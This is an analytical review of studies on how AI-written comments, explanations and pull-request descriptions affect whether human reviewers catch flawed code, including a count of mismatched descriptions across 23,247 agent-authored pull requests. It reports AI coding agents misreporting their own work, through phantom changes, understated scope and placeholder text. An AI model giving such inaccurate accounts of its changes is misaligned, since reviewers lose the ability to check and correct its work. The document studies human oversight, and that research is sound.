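The incorrect assertion goes through the first list and keeps each value that is also in the second list and occurs exactly once in the function's result. It then sorts the kept values and requires the result to match them. The "exactly once" condition doesn't remove duplicates, though it appears to, because it counts occurrences in the result rather than among the kept values. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1]. The assertion keeps both 1s from the first list, because 1 occurs once in the result, and gets [1, 1]. That doesn't match [1], so the assertion stops the program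 even though the result is correct.

Among participants who saw the correct assertion, 92% recognised it as correct, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one recognised it as incorrect. This was the widest gap for any function in the experiment.

The researchers define a correct assertion as one that never rejects a right result, though it may accept some wrong ones. A function that always returned an empty list would satisfy the correct assertion here, since an empty list has no element that could break the rule. Participants therefore also rated how completely each assertion captured the function's behaviour.

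Kaufman and colleagues took 26 functions from HumanEval, a standard set of small Python problems. Each came with one correct and one incorrect assertion that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written for an earlier study. They recruited 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, and gave each 10 items. Every item showed a function, a short English statement of its purpose with examples, and an assertion. Participants assumed that the function was right, decided whether the assertion described it correctly, and rated their confidence on a scale up to 5.

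Four in five items also had a comment that put the assertion into English. The researchers used comments that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written, checked them by hand and sorted them by how well they matched the assertion:

| Comment | Relation to the assertion | Example, for the correct assertion about common elements | Estimated response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No comment | No comment | 94.3 s |
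| Exact | Equivalent | Returned elements are in both lists, and the result is sorted and unique | 114.5 s |
| Over-specified | Stricter | Adds that each element occurs exactly once in both lists | 109.6 s |
| Under-specified | Looser | Leaves out that the elements are unique | 111.8 s |
| Incorrect | Adds some conditions and omits others | Requires all the common elements, and leaves out sorting and uniqueness | 105.3 s |

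Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. The odds of a correct judgement were 2.94 times as high for correct assertions as for incorrect ones. Participants' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they had judged it correctly.

The participants accepted 73.9% of the sound assertions and 51.0% of the flawed ones. In signal detection terms, these pooled rates give a d' of about 0.6 and a c of about −0.3, meaning that participants could tell sound assertions from flawed ones to some extent but leaned towards accepting. They took 97 seconds on average to accept an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds to reject one. Neither programming experience nor familiarity with assertions predicted accuracy.

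### What the comments changed

The researchers preregistered a prediction that comments would help and that their quality would matter. They found no overall benefit, and even exact comments were not significantly better than no comment. People spent longer on items that had a comment, so they probably read it.

Participants' odds of judging correctly were 0.58 times as high with under-specified comments, which left something out, as with exact ones (p = 0.037). They were also more confident with under-specified comments than with none (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5, p = 0.005). This fits the idea that understanding the text feels like understanding the code. Kaufman and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Jürgen Börstler and Barbara Paech, in which comments that went beyond restating the code made it seem more readable without necessarily improving comprehension. Under-specified comments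 are the most worrying kind for code review because they resemble descriptions that understate the scope of a change.

The evidence that these comments do harm is weaker than it first looks. Accuracy was 62.7% with no comment and 54.3% with an under-specified one, a drop that Kaufman and colleagues describe only as anecdotal. They analysed about 720 responses. If these were spread evenly over the five conditions, each had about 144, and a gap of 8.4 points is roughly one and a half standard errors. They also did not correct for multiple comparisons. A p-value of 0.037 would not remain significant after correction for even two comparisons, though the confidence result would after correction for several.

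The researchers also found no difference between the comments' effects on correct and incorrect assertions, so the comments did not measurably make participants more willing to accept them. Participants generally leaned towards acceptance, which Kaufman and colleagues suggest may reflect a bias in favour of AI-generated specifications or the greater mental effort of showing that a logical statement is wrong. Neither reason depends on the explanation being persuasive. The experiment supports the claim about false understanding better than the claim that the text itself makes people more likely to approve.

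To learn how people reached their judgements, the researchers asked 10 more programmers to think aloud while judging five of the functions, always with an exact comment. In 31 of the 50 responses, participants started with the English text (the statement of purpose or the comment) and then checked their understanding against the code. In seven they started with the code, and in ten they moved back and forth. The model did not write all of the English text, since the statement of purpose came with the benchmark.

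Participants judged the assertion wrong in 29 responses, and in 18 of those they worked through a counterexample. In 14 of the 18, they already suspected a fault and used the counterexample to confirm it. This suggests that people look for counterexamples mainly after something has made them suspicious, so a reader reassured by the text may never look for one. When participants relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases.

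People who think explanations help point out that this experiment included the statement of purpose in every condition, even the one without comments, so it could not measure the benefit of knowing what the code is for. The functions were also short enough to read in full, so reviewers had little need for comments to direct their attention.

English text also helped participants in the think-aloud sessions. They often compared the assertion with the documentation one requirement at a time, and did so at least once on most of the assertions that people in the main experiment had found easy. One participant noticed this way that an assertion omitted the requirement that a value be an integer.

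The main experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. Taken at face value, the odds ratio between under-specified and exact comments implies that people were right about two-thirds of the time with exact comments, a few percentage points more often than with no comments. Kaufman and colleagues cite other studies in which programmers understood code better when it had comments based on expert guidance, or annotations containing formally verified assertions.

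Participants judged single assertions about small functions, not diffs. Kaufman and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with more complex code, but they did not test this. Reviewers of a longer change can more easily miss a fault when the description is misleading, but they also have more to gain from a good description.

### Comments and the code that programmers adopt

Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, measured what programmers did with AI-generated code rather than what they thought of it. They recruited people online who knew JavaScript and gave each a problem from LeetCode, a programming practice website. Participants first spent up to 10 minutes working on it alone. They then received a GPT-4 solution, with or without comments, and could copy all, part or none of it. The final sample was 173 participants, after the researchers removed people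 who had apparently looked for outside help or put in little effort.

The researchers measured adoption by comparing each person's final code with the AI's. Two measures counted identical lines, ignoring comments and spacing, and two came from JPlag, a plagiarism detector that compares the structure of programs even when their names differ. The researchers combined all four into a single score.

Participants who saw comments ended up with code more like the AI's. The effect was 0.336 (p = 0.027), which is about a third of a standard deviation if the combined score follows the usual scaling. Development expertise had no significant effect, and neither did its interaction with comments. The paper reports a p-value of 0.46 for the overall model, which doesn't fit the F statistic of 2.724 and is probably a misprint for 0.046.

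The effect is modest, at a third of a standard deviation, and other differences may have contributed to it. The researchers prompted GPT-4 separately for the two versions, asking for meaningful comments in one and none in the other, so the code itself may also have differed. They suggest that experienced programmers, who can understand uncommented code, may have taken the comments as a sign of quality. Comments, like careful-looking descriptions, are weak evidence of quality when a model wrote them.

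Yet the experiment does not show that anyone relied too much on AI. Every solution was correct and passed all of LeetCode's tests, so adopting more of the code was a good decision. On a hopeful reading, the comments helped people understand the code and see that it was worth using. As in the invented example, only flawed code could show whether the comments also lead people to adopt bad solutions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that error-free code is unrealistic and suggest repeating the study with code that contains errors.

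### Reasons attached to a review

*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real code review. Its 34 participants, about half of them working developers, judged nine real pull requests to an open-source collection of Python algorithms, each changing fewer than 55 lines. GPT-4o had reviewed the changes and recommended accepting or rejecting each one, so the explanations came from an automated reviewer, not from the author of the change.

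Participants saw three pull requests in each of three formats: the recommendation alone, the recommendation with a list of review comments giving the reasons, and the recommendation and comments with longer explanations that appeared when they pointed at highlighted code. They had to accept or reject each change and write down why.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Trust rating (out of 5) | Average time |
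|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 66.7% | 3.41 | 164 s |
| Recommendation and review comments | 89.2% | 3.77 | 148 s |
| Recommendation, comments and detailed explanations | 77.5% | 3.99 | 166 s |

Adding review comments raised agreement by over 22 percentage points, the only difference in agreement that stayed significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The comments averaged 320 words, which take more than a minute to read at an ordinary pace, but participants who saw them took no longer to decide. They must have skimmed the comments or spent less time on the code. If they spent less time on the code, the comments replaced some of the checking they should have supported.

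The results would also fit with the comments being helpful. Gao and colleagues included only cases in which the AI's recommendation matched the project's own decision, so any increase in agreement with the AI was also an increase in accuracy by that standard. The AI recommended rejecting five of the nine changes, so its comments did not simply encourage people to approve. The study did not test whether participants would have followed the comments as readily when the recommendation was wrong. A fault in the random assignment also made some pull requests appear more often in one format than in another, which could explain part of the difference.

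Agreement did not rise further when explanations were detailed. Participants trusted the version with detailed explanations most, but agreed with it less often than with the version that had only review comments. The drop was not significant after correction. Every written answer that expressed disagreement with the AI's reasoning or uncertainty about it came from people who had seen the detailed explanations. Gao and colleagues suggest that the extra detail gave reviewers more to object to.

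One participant found the AI's argument plausible but thought it contradicted the AI's recommendation to reject the change, and accepted the change. The project had rejected that pull request, so this counted as disagreeing with a correct recommendation. Checking in this way whether the reasons support the conclusion would have been useful if the AI had been wrong.

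## The case that it depends on the cost of checking

AutoSD's explanations seem to have helped people judge patches, while the comments in the assertion experiment did not measurably help. Some researchers think such results are compatible, because explanations differ in how much work they save. On this view, people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it, often without noticing. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be preferable to accepting the answer blindly or redoing the work. Otherwise the reader's choice is the same as before, though the explanation may be slightly reassuring.

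### When a check is worth the time

A simple inequality captures the reviewer's side of this. Checking a change is worth the time when

p × q × L > C

Here p is the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the change is flawed, and q is the chance that checking would find the flaw. L is the hours the team loses if it merges a flawed change, and C is the hours the check takes. The left side is the time checking saves on average. The inequality leaves out the time reviewers spend on false alarms and on fixing the flaws they find.

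Suppose a reviewer believes that 10% of an agent's changes are flawed, expects a check to find 60% of the flaws, and expects each merged flaw to take 20 hours to deal with. Checking saves 0.10 × 0.6 × 20 = 1.2 hours on average. If the check takes 1.5 hours, a reviewer who cares only about hours will approve the change without checking. An explanation that points out the risky lines might cut the check to half an hour, which would make it worth doing.

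But the same text may also make the change look better. If the reviewer now believes that only 3% of such changes are flawed, they will expect the check to save 0.03 × 0.6 × 20 = 0.36 hours. That is less than the half hour it takes, so the reviewer stops checking even though the explanation has cut the checking time to a third.

Lowering a reviewer's estimate of a change's risk does no harm if the new estimate is accurate. A reviewer who checks a change less closely because it is safer saves time. Explanations do harm when they lower the estimate as much for flawed changes as for sound ones, as an agent's uniformly careful descriptions may do.

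An explanation can also raise q by directing the reviewer to the right lines, or lower it by giving a confident reason why a suspicious line is fine. With p at 10% and a half-hour check, checking is no longer worthwhile once q falls below 25%.

People who expect explanations to help are therefore mostly talking about C and q, while people who expect them to persuade are mostly talking about p. The same explanation can have both effects.

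A reviewer can also write the change from scratch. That makes sense when writing it takes about as long as checking it, as it might for a two-line fix. An explanation is then not very useful.

### Fewer flaws, fewer checks

The inequality also shows why reviewers would check less as models improve. With a half-hour check, q at 0.6 and L at 20 hours, checking is worthwhile only while more than about 4.2% of changes are flawed. The table assumes a reviewer who knows the true rate of flawed changes and always follows the inequality.

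| Share of changes that are flawed | Time a check saves on average | Does the reviewer check? | Flawed changes merged per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 h | Yes | 40 |
| 5% | 0.6 h | Yes | 20 |
| 4% | 0.48 h | No | 40 |
| 2% | 0.24 h | No | 20 |

When the share of flawed changes falls from 5% to 4%, the number of merged flaws doubles. The share has to fall to 2% before the number of merged flaws is back to what it was at 5%.

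By the reviewer's own accounting, stopping the checks is still the right decision. Over 1,000 changes with 5% flawed, the team spends 500 hours on checks and loses 400 to the flaws that slip through. With 4% flawed, it skips the checks and loses 800 hours, which is 100 fewer in total. The accounting is wrong if L leaves out harm to other people, such as customers whose payments go wrong. If the full loss from a merged flaw were 60 hours, checking would be worthwhile until the share of flawed changes fell to about 1.4%.

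Real reviewers don't know p exactly and wouldn't all stop on the same day, so an actual decline would be more gradual. Other changes would also discourage checking. The mistakes that remain may be harder to find, which lowers q, and agents that take on bigger tasks write longer changes, which raises C.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that the usual definition of overreliance can't be applied until the outcome is known. In its example, a person who is right 60% of the time and feels unsure acts sensibly by accepting the answer of an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when that answer is wrong. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate when the person defers to whichever of the two is more likely to be right. By that standard, a merged defect isn't enough to show that the reviewer was careless, because that also depends on what the reviewer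 had reason to expect.

### Explanations that raised acceptance

Much of the early evidence for explanations came from tasks on which the AI was far better than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Anything that made those people trust the AI more would have raised their scores, much as explanation A did in the invented example. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) therefore used questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

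Their main study had 1,626 users, recruited online. Some judged 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, and others answered 20 logic questions of the kind used in the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or phrases. For the logic questions, it was a short argument that the researchers had adapted from a preparation book. They wrote the arguments for wrong answers themselves, in the same style, because the book had none.

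On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. They reached 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score, which was better than either the people or the AI alone. They reached 88% when they also saw an explanation. None of the explanations significantly improved overall accuracy over the confidence score on any of the three tasks. The explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether or not it was right, so the losses on wrong recommendations roughly cancelled the gains on correct ones.

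The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, explaining its recommendation improved accuracy by 5% over showing its confidence score. Most of these mistakes were on reviews that people found easy to judge unaided. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to rely on it less. Participants could notice because they learned the right answer after every question, which a code reviewer almost never does.

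The researchers also asked participants how they had used the AI. In a sample of the answers, 42% mentioned using the explanations, but only 5% said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning, fewer than the 9% who had used the highlights to read faster. On the logic questions, just 2% reported checking, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that checking takes more effort there. To find the flaw in an argument for answer B, a person has to do most of the work of answering the question.

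### Solving mazes with an AI

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, thought that experiments like this had covered only cases in which checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task. They used a framework from behavioural economics in which people choose how hard to think by weighing effort against reward. It predicts that explanations will reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

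They tested this on mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to pick the right one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right exactly 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Participants had practised with the AI and seen it make mistakes. In some conditions an explanation highlighted the AI's path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

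In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no measurable difference on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. On mazes of 50 by 50, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. A maze that size takes a lot of work to solve, but it is easy to check whether the highlighted path crosses a wall. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted that the path would also help on the 25 by 25 mazes.

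A second experiment presented the same path in words ("left, up, right, up" and so on), so participants had to trace it through the maze themselves. People relied on wrong suggestions more with the written path than with the highlighted one on the middle-sized and largest mazes. In a further analysis, the written path did no better than no explanation on any size of maze. Both explanations contained the same information, but the written one took more work to use. A pull request description is closer to the written path, since the reviewer has to match its sentences to lines of the diff.

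The remaining experiments varied how obvious the mistakes were and what people stood to gain:

- Fifteen people saw the highlighted path turn blue after it crossed a wall. None of them accepted a wrong suggestion.
- Another 114 people earned one cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They relied on wrong suggestions less when the pay was higher.
- In the last experiment, 76 people could do a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits, or accept fewer credits and get an explanation too. They gave up about 17 more credits for the explanation on a middle-sized maze than on a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

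The pay result matters for code review because the bonus corresponds to L. A reviewer whose team rewards quick approvals, and who never hears about the defects that got through, is in a situation similar to the one-cent condition.

These experiments are the best support for the cost argument, since the researchers changed one cost at a time and overreliance moved as predicted in most cases. But the explanations were simulated, and a wrong suggestion always came with a path that visibly broke the rules. Vasconcelos and colleagues concede that real systems don't give such ideal explanations. When a language model misunderstands a code change, its explanation will usually read like a correct one.

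The maze results also don't show that an explanation adds reassurance when it fails to make checking easier. The written paths didn't help, but they didn't increase overreliance either, whereas Bansal and colleagues did find an increase. Perhaps a list of turns is less persuasive than an argument or a highlighted phrase.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations didn't help in the earlier result because the reviews were too easy to judge and the arguments for the logic questions were too hard to follow. That is plausible, but one could say the same of almost any experiment in which explanations failed. The theory makes a testable prediction only if someone measures beforehand how much effort checking takes, as the researchers in effect did by choosing the sizes of the mazes.

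### Which explanations people can check

Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the experiment with Bansal, went further, arguing that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In their view, whether the explanation accurately reports how the AI reached the answer is largely irrelevant.

Their main evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier studies. For each result, they recorded whether the explanations allowed verification and whether people and AI together did better than either alone. The explanations allowed verification in five cases, and the team did better in all five. The team did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's recommendation and confidence without an explanation was also enough for the team to do better. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed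 verification after the results were known, and someone else might have sorted a few of the studies differently.

They compare good explanations to the solutions of certain mathematical puzzles, which are hard to find but easy to check. It can take a very long time to colour a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each connection once. A path through a maze is also easy to check, as is a passage from a trusted source giving Einstein's birthplace. Showing the words that led an AI to call a film review positive doesn't make its answer easy to check, since the rest of the review may say the opposite.

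An AI that is usually wrong can still be useful if its explanations always show whether it is right. Fok and Weld imagine such an AI, which sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time. One user, Avery, is right 80% of the time alone. Avery accepts the AI's correct answers and works out the rest, reaching 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Another user, Blake, improves from 50% to 55% in the same way.

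Verification may work in only one direction. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that it has none. A small change to the question can also make an explanation much less useful. If the task is to say which of three exits is closest, Fok and Weld expect a path to the recommended exit to be little help, because the person would also need to see paths to the other two exits.

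A failing test can prove in seconds that a code change is flawed, but usually no check that short can prove that it has no flaws, because that is a claim about every input the program might receive. In the cattrs case, a single hook refuted the agent's claim about preserving custom hooks, but even three working hooks would not have confirmed it. Authors write descriptions to support their changes, so they are usually arguing for the conclusion that is harder to verify.

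Fok and Weld also describe two ways an explanation that doesn't allow verification can mislead. The AI may give a believable reason for a wrong answer, so the explanation raises no suspicion. Or it may give a bad reason for a correct answer. The person may then reject that answer, and at best has to solve the problem from scratch. In code review, the second case would be a sound fix with a muddled description.

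### Explanations in place of evidence

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested how people judge claims when they read an explanation with and without the evidence behind it. They asked 80 people recruited online to judge 20 factual claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a collection that people had written, using Wikipedia, to fool others. Five groups of 16 saw different material: only the claim, ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation GPT-3.5 had written from those passages, both the explanation and the passages, or two GPT-3.5 explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The single explanation included a verdict, which was right 78% of the time.

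People who read the explanation were about as accurate as people who read the passages (74% and 73% correct, against 59% for people who read neither), and they took 1.01 minutes per claim instead of 2.53. But their accuracy depended heavily on whether the explanation was right. They were correct 87% of the time when it was right and 35% of the time when it was wrong. On the claims where the explanation was wrong, people who saw only the claim were correct 49% of the time.

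The table shows how often each group's answers matched the verdict in the single explanation, whether or not the group had seen it. Treating a match as acceptance gives a rough d' and c for each group.

| What participants saw | Matched a correct verdict | Matched a wrong verdict | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Passages | 79% | 46% | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.7 | −0.8 |
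| Passages and explanation | 87% | 57% | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 44% | 0.8 | −0.2 |

People who saw only the explanation leaned furthest towards the AI's verdict. They were no better than people who had the passages at telling its good verdicts from its bad ones, and probably a bit worse. But with 16 people in each group, small differences in d' mean little.

Si and colleagues offered explanations for both sides as a remedy, and these reduced overreliance. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% when the single explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% when it was right. In the table, d' barely changes and c moves most of the way back towards zero, so the remedy made people less inclined to follow the AI but not noticeably better at judging it.

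The group that saw both the passages and the explanation is the closest to a code reviewer, who always has the diff. It took 2.7 minutes per claim, about as long as the group with only the passages, even though the explanation cited the passages it relied on. It also wasn't significantly more accurate. The group with only the explanation resembles a reviewer who approves a pull request after reading just its description. That group saved a minute and a half per claim by not looking at the evidence.

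Participants sometimes caught a wrong explanation without any evidence, most often because it contradicted itself. One explanation labeled a claim about the burial of Charles Evans Hughes false and then gave facts that supported it. "The explanation sounds like it's actually agreeing with the claim," one participant wrote. Checking for contradictions takes little effort and also works on descriptions of code changes, but newer models probably contradict themselves less often than GPT-3.5 did in 2023.

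### From mazes to pull requests

All these tasks differ from code review in ways that could matter. Participants needed no specialist training and chose between a few answers, one of which was right. A reviewer looks for an unknown number of flaws in work that may take days to understand, and can run the code, ask a colleague or request changes. Bansal and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to experts making important decisions.

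The AI in these experiments got between 16% and 35% of the questions wrong, so people had good reason to be suspicious. The inequality implies that reviewers who come to believe an agent is wrong much less often will check less than these participants did.

Long changes may still leave more room for explanations to help. The short functions in the assertion experiment were somewhat like the small mazes, and a change across 40 files is more like the largest one. The comparison depends on whether an explanation of such a change can make mistakes as visible as a line through a maze wall, and nobody has tested that with reviewers.

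### Readers who cannot check the code

More and more people get programs from AI that they cannot read, so they can check only the explanation. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* describes a study in which ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development judged analyses that an AI had done by writing code. None had worked as a programmer or data scientist, though all used marketing data in their jobs.

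The analyses covered 27 weeks of sales and advertising figures for an imaginary television company. Participants saw a description of the AI's methods and results but not the code. The researchers had corrected by hand any descriptions that didn't match the code, and every analysis had at least one flaw that a careful reader could find in the description. They warned participants at each task that the AI often made mistakes, asked them to restate its methods in their own words, and offered a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee to the three people who did best.

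Participants caught no flaw consistently. They all missed some flaws that could have led to bad decisions, and many of the others were noticed by only one person. In one analysis, the AI tried to explain sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays. Most participants missed this, though it is the kind of thing a marketing professional knows. Participants were better at spotting errors in the text than omissions, which suggests that reviewers may not notice when a description understates the scope of a change.

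In terms of the inequality, the warnings raised p, the bonus raised L, and the descriptions were short enough to keep C low. But the participants had little chance of finding the flaw, and when q is close to zero, checking isn't worthwhile however little effort the text takes to read. One chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results".

The researchers then recruited 18 new participants and tried to make the text easier to assess. They split each description into clear steps and, for half of the tasks each person saw, listed two alternatives to each step. One analysis was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but had tested only $1,000. Five of the original ten participants had noticed this flaw. Eight of nine noticed it with steps alone, but only four of nine did with steps and alternatives. Several of the alternatives were technical,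 and some participants found them hard to evaluate. But on four of the eight tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, even though the alternatives didn't point to those flaws. The groups were too small to show much about why.

Since every analysis was flawed, the study can't show whether participants would have accepted sound analyses more readily. It also had no group that saw the results without an explanation. It does show that telling people to be suspicious, and paying them for it, isn't enough when they don't know how to test what they are reading.

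Scientists who write their own programs are in between. They can read code, but many have no colleague who reviews it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* analysed 527 researchers' accounts of one occasion on which they had used AI for programming. In 52.8% of the accounts they described running the code, which is usually the easiest check available. Only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. The researchers' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they described. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves. They were recalling single episodes and may have left out checks they took for granted. But if the pattern is real, people's sense of q comes largely from how they feel about the AI and their own skill, and an explanation that makes them feel more competent could raise their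 sense of q without making any flaw easier to find.

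## How often generated descriptions misstate the change

An invented change to a program that takes card payments removes one check and adds another:

```
  def charge(card, amount):
-     if amount > 10000:
-         require_approval(card)
+     if amount <= 0:
+         raise ValueError("Amount must be positive")
      return bank.charge(card, amount)
```

Payments over 10,000 no longer need approval, and the program now refuses any payment of zero or less. An agent might describe this diff in any of these ways:

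| Description | Relation to the diff |
|---|---|
| "Reject zero and negative amounts. Drop the approval step for payments over 10,000." | Accurate |
| "Reject zero and negative amounts and log each rejection. Drop the approval step for payments over 10,000." | Phantom change: the diff doesn't log anything |
| "Reject zero and negative amounts." | Understated scope: the approval step has gone too |

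A reviewer who checks the diff for each thing the description mentions will notice that the logging is missing. The same check won't expose the understated description, because everything it says is true and nothing in it points to the lines that removed the approval step. The understated description resembles the under-specified comments in the assertion experiment, which were associated with less accurate judgements than exact comments were.

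A description can also mention the right parts of a diff but misstate what they do. If the new check read `amount < 0`, payments of zero would go through, and the description "Reject zero and negative amounts" would be false.

Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, observed a programmer relying on a comment that misdescribed the code. They asked 17 people, mostly students, to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a string and to settle ties alphabetically. Participants could choose among five AI-generated solutions, all of them incorrect. One solution began with a comment stating that it resolved ties alphabetically, but the code did not. A participant chose it and gave "reading the comments on what it was doing" as a key reason, having run the code on the supplied example, which contained a tie, without noticing the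 fault. Two others also missed the fault and accepted similar solutions, but did not cite a comment.

### A count across 23,247 pull requests

In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Jingzhi Gong and colleagues looked for mismatches between descriptions and code in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. The pull requests came from public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars (user bookmarks). Pham and Ghaleb (2026) used the same collection in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* and date its agent pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. The results therefore describe agents running on models that are now more than a year old.

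Since nobody could read that many pull requests closely, Gong and colleagues scored each description with simple rules. The score has three parts:

- Scope adequacy (s_s) measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code that changed.
- File-type consistency (s_f) measures whether the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, are among the files that changed.
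- Task-type alignment (s_t) measures whether the wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix or a new feature.

The researchers combined the parts into a single number between 0 and 1:

s = 0.3 × s_s + 0.4 × s_f + 0.3 × s_t

File types have the largest weight because they provide the most concrete evidence. For example, a description that claims new tests does not match a change that touches no test files. A score below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch.

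By this measure, 406 of the pull requests (1.7%) had a seriously mismatched description. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Among types of change, it was highest for routine maintenance (4.0%) and refactoring (3.5%), which reorganises code without changing what it does. It was 1.0% to 1.5% for new features, documentation and tests.

Two annotators sorted 432 pull requests by hand according to the kind of mismatch between description and change. Phantom changes made up 45.4%, understated scope 22.0%, and placeholder text, which is generic wording that gives little information about the change, 18.8%. Five rarer kinds made up the rest.

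The 432 are a different group from the 406. They include descriptions with only a partial mismatch, and many came from pull requests the score had already flagged. The percentages therefore overrepresent the kinds of mismatch the score is good at finding.

They also depend heavily on Copilot, which supplied 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests. Phantom changes made up 74.0% of Copilot's mismatches, whereas understated scope was the most common kind for Cursor (52.8%), Devin (41.0%) and OpenAI Codex (41.9%). For most of the agents, then, the most common fault was understated scope, which is harder to notice than phantom changes when checking the description's claims against the diff.

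### What the score misses

The weights limit which mismatches the score can detect. If each part runs from 0 to 1, as the formula implies, a description that gets the file types completely wrong and everything else right scores 0.6, just low enough to count as a mismatch. A description that gets 0 for length because it is far too short for the change, but full marks on the other two parts, scores 0.7 and passes, so a single sentence about a 2,000-line change could pass.

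No part of the score compares a sentence with what the code does. "Reject zero and negative amounts" would get the same score whether the new check read `amount <= 0` or `amount < 0`. Reviewers need to know when a description falsely claims that a program validates its input, and the rules can't detect this. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the score may miss subtle mismatches and penalise short but accurate descriptions.

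They tested the score on 600 pull requests that two of them had labelled by hand. Its precision was 0.742, meaning that about three-quarters of the descriptions it flagged were clear mismatches. Its recall was 0.548, meaning that it found only a little over half of the clear mismatches in the sample. A simple correction multiplies the flagged share by the precision, to remove the false alarms, and divides by the recall, to add back the misses:

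1.7% × 0.742 / 0.548 ≈ 2.4%

That correction would be reasonable if the 600 had been a random sample. But Gong and colleagues chose them to cover each agent, type of task and range of scores, so low scores were probably much more common among the 600 than in the whole collection, and recall depends on the mix of scores.

The published precision and recall are consistent with a sample containing 42 clear mismatches, in which the score flagged 31 pull requests, 23 of them correctly. Flagged pull requests would then make up about 5% of the sample, three times their share of the whole collection. The score missed 19 mismatches among the 569 pull requests it did not flag, or 3.3%. If the same rate held for all unflagged pull requests, about 4.6% of all descriptions would be mismatched, almost double the corrected figure.

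Even 4.6% could be too high, because a sample chosen by score may include many cases just above the threshold, where mismatches are probably more common. We can't tell which figure is closer to the true rate without knowing how heavily the researchers sampled each group. In all of these estimates, the researchers also counted partial mismatches as matches.

### What happened to the mismatched pull requests

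Projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with mismatched descriptions and 80.0% of the others. It is tempting to conclude that reviewers notice false descriptions and reject the changes, but the breakdown by agent makes that much less clear:

| Agent | Mismatched pull requests | Accepted, mismatched | Accepted, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 of 2,675 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
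| Cursor | 31 of 682 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 of 220 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 of 16,779 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 11 of 2,891 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All five | 406 of 23,247 (1.7%) | 28.3% | 80.0% |
| All except Copilot | 172 of 20,572 (0.8%) | about 62% | about 82% |

Without Copilot, the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to about 20, and Codex accounts for most of the rest. The other three agents had only 44 mismatched pull requests between them, and none showed a statistically significant difference individually. Gong and colleagues found that the association held after they controlled for the size of the change, the type of task and the agent. That is good evidence that the association is real, but it varies greatly between agents.

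Copilot's mismatched pull requests seem to have been unusual. The researchers advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", so some of these pull requests may have contained a plan for work that the agent never finished. Maintainers can close an empty pull request without comparing its description with the code.

The review and comment counts don't suggest that reviewers often caught false claims either. Mismatched pull requests had fewer reviews on average than the others (0.42 against 0.74) and fewer comments (0.37 against 0.64), though the researchers rate both differences as negligible in size.

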